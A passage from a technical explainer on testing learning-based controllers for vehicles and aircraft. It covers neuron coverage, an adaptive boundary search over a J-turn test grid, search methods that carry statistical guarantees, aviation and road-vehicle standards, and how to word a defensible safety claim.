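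*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the best result for a coverage measure. It counted only the pathways through the network that its analysis had marked as critical, and found a significant positive correlation between coverage of these pathways and the share of failed tests in every model. This result supports targeted measures more than the original one, which counts all neurons equally. It also makes coverage a way to provoke failures rather than a score that shows when testing is complete.

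Researchers still disagree about newer versions of neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a criterion that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs.

Neuron coverage also does not measure the order or timing of errors in a closed loop. Testers of a camera-based controller can reasonably use it to vary the test images, but not to decide that testing is finished.

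### An adaptive search over a coverage grid

A tester can combine coverage with search by looking for the boundary between success and failure on a grid. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this for a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. They also ran the whole grid, so the search results can be compared with the full results.

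The controller is a learned schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands. It doesn't use a camera. The grid had six variables:

| Variable | Levels tested |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
| Wait before starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
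| Driving time after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s |

This gives 1,152 combinations. The researchers accepted a run if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a half-turn and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. They accepted 195 runs (16.9%), although the controller's reported success rate under its development conditions was 90.11%.

The search worked in four stages:

1. It ran every combination of the lowest and highest levels in each type of weather (128 runs).
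2. Where two runs on the same line of the grid had different results, it tested the point halfway between them, and repeated this until it had located the change (60 runs).
3. It tested points in the middle of the grid (32 runs).
4. It tested every neighbour of each accepted point (411 runs).

It repeated the second and fourth stages until there was nothing new to test. It used 631 runs, covering 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points.

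The researchers calculated two coverage scores. The first is the share of each variable's levels that appear in at least one run, and the search scored 100%. This measure is very weak because four well-chosen runs would also score 100% on this grid. The second is the share of the boundary that the search found. Every accepted point was on the boundary, so this score was 181 out of 195, or 92.8%.

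The 14 missing points were in two small groups, at reverse speeds of 14 and 18 metres per second with the earliest counter-steering. All 68 points that the search tested in those two areas had failed, so it missed the few successes among them. In a mostly safe controller, the same method could miss small regions of failure, which is much more serious. The runway marking that misled the network in Chakraborty and Bansal's study created a small failure region of this kind, away from the extremes.

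Computing the boundary score also requires results for the whole grid. A tester who stopped after 631 runs would know of 181 accepted points, but not that there were 195 in total.

Which gaps the search can find depends on the grid's variables and levels. The lowest friction level was 0.6, for rain, so the results don't cover ice. No run used a reverse speed between 10 and 14 metres per second, so the search would miss a change in behaviour confined to that range. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also left out sensing errors and other road users.

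The overall success rate also depends on these choices. Every run with a wait of 0.5 seconds failed, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it in the scene. Excluding those runs raises the success rate from 16.9% to 22.6%. Neither figure is the chance of success on a road, because the grid gives every combination equal weight.

Time of day made almost no difference in this study (16.8% by day and 17.0% at night), as expected for a controller that doesn't use images. It could be one of the most important variables for a camera-based controller, so a grid that suits one system can't simply be copied to another.

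### Searches that carry guarantees

Some search methods do come with a guarantee, but its conditions can be hard to meet.

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random runs | A failure rate below about 3/n after n clean runs, with 95% confidence | The runs match real use |
| Search mixed with random runs | The same limit, based on the random share | The tester fixes that share in advance |
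| Importance sampling | A correct estimate on average | The proposal can reach every failure |
| Every point on a grid | No failure at any grid point | The simulator is deterministic |
| Tree search with widening | Convergence to the best sequence | Unlimited runs |
| Evenly spaced tests | No failure between the tests | A known limit on how fast the outcome changes |

The second method is the easiest to add to AST. In each run, with probability 0.1, the tester draws the disturbances and starting state at random from the operating conditions instead of letting the search choose them. Each run then has a failure probability of at least 0.1 × p, however poorly the search performs. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 30/n, or 0.6% for 5,000 runs. Running 500 random tests alone would give the same limit, so the search doesn't strengthen the statistical guarantee,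 though it may find failures that the random runs miss.

The guarantee for tree search has little practical use because it requires unlimited runs. With only two disturbances to choose from, a tester could in principle try all of the roughly one trillion sequences from one starting state, which would give a complete answer for that state and those disturbances.

The last method uses dispersion to give a guarantee. Suppose that moving the aircraft's starting position by 1 metre changes its closest distance to the taxiway edge by at most 2 metres. If the tester tests every half metre, every starting position is within 0.25 metres of a tested one, so their closest distances to the edge differ by at most half a metre. If every tested aircraft stays at least 1 metre from the edge, an aircraft from any untested start will stay at least half a metre from it.

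The 2-metre limit is hard to establish because a camera-based controller can react quite differently after a small movement, for instance when a misleading marking comes into view. More tests can provide evidence for a limit but can't prove it. Bayesian optimization has the same weakness, since any probability it gives for an undiscovered failure depends on its statistical model of how smoothly the results vary.

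A formal proof also carries a guarantee, but only for the model it uses, including any surrogate camera.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed aviation guidance on this question. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA sets objectives and describes ways of meeting them that it expects to accept. Those most relevant to coverage ask the developer to:

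- confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD, with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness"
- evaluate performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters
- check that small input changes, such as sensor noise, don't upset the network anywhere in the ODD
- test adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs.

Stefani and colleagues interpret the first item as a demand to cover every relevant combination, but the text doesn't specify what level of completeness is necessary or how finely to divide each parameter. Its requirement for pairs is also much weaker than requiring a full grid. Stefani and colleagues report that, in a case study, EASA and Collins Aerospace checked completeness by looking at a plot of how the examples were distributed.

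*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use. AST could contribute to the work on adverse and adversarial inputs. EASA's concept paper suggests using optimization tools to look for inputs that mislead a network, and AST extends that idea from single inputs to sequences. An AST search that finds no failures would not meet the coverage objectives, because the AST reward doesn't make the search visit the whole ODD.

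The guidance is still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

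A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September suggests questions for them to ask developers, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the developer will detect worsening performance after the system enters service. Developers cannot answer the second question with tests run before release.

A common industry standard is also unfinished. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with use cases and other supporting documents due in June 2027. Until the standard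 is published, a developer can follow the draft but can't claim to comply with the final version.

### What road-vehicle standards ask for

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by hardware and software faults. ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system doesn't perform well enough. A network that misreads a faded line falls under ISO 21448. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose the variables for their grid using that standard's idea of a triggering condition, which is a condition in which a system without faults can still perform badly.

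Under ISO 21448, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Failure search suits this goal well because each failure it finds makes an unknown scenario known, but it can't show how many unknown scenarios remain. To estimate that, developers need random or representative driving, with the sample sizes that the 3/n formula implies.

UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An AST search that finds no failures can support the claim that the developer looked hard for failures of a stated kind, but the claim that failures are rare needs other evidence.

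The Dutch research organization TNO (2025) considers both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for AI systems that learn from data, partly because it is hard to specify an ODD mathematically. TNO makes this point in a flyer for its own work on testing, but the difficulty is real, because every coverage percentage depends on a list of conditions that someone chose.

### How to word a claim

A developer might summarize the taxiing tests like this:

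> Adaptive stress testing covered the operational design domain and found no failures under realistic image disturbances. The controller is therefore safe with 95% confidence.

The claim that the controller is safe across its operational design domain (ODD), with a 95% figure attached, is indefensible. The search didn't cover the ODD, and there is no evidence that a camera would record the pixel patterns the solver produced. The search also didn't draw its runs at random, so it can't support the 95% figure. To be meaningful, the claim also needs a failure rate, a definition of failure and a version of the controller.

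A defensible version reports the random runs and the search separately, and states what each left out:

In 400 simulated taxis with one fixed version of the controller, no aircraft was more than 10 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds. The runs used one runway in X-Plane 11, with 100 runs in each of four cloud conditions, random times between 9 am and 3 pm, and random starts within 5 metres and 20 degrees of the centreline. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for an equal mix of these cloud conditions is below 0.75% per run. In N further runs from a start near the centreline, tree search found no failures when it pushed the rudder command left or right with pixel changes of 0.027. It found a failure with changes of 0.028. A failure may still exist at 0.027, and the search result does not contribute to the 0.75% limit. Neither test included low sun, added markings on the tarmac, other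 runways or a real camera.
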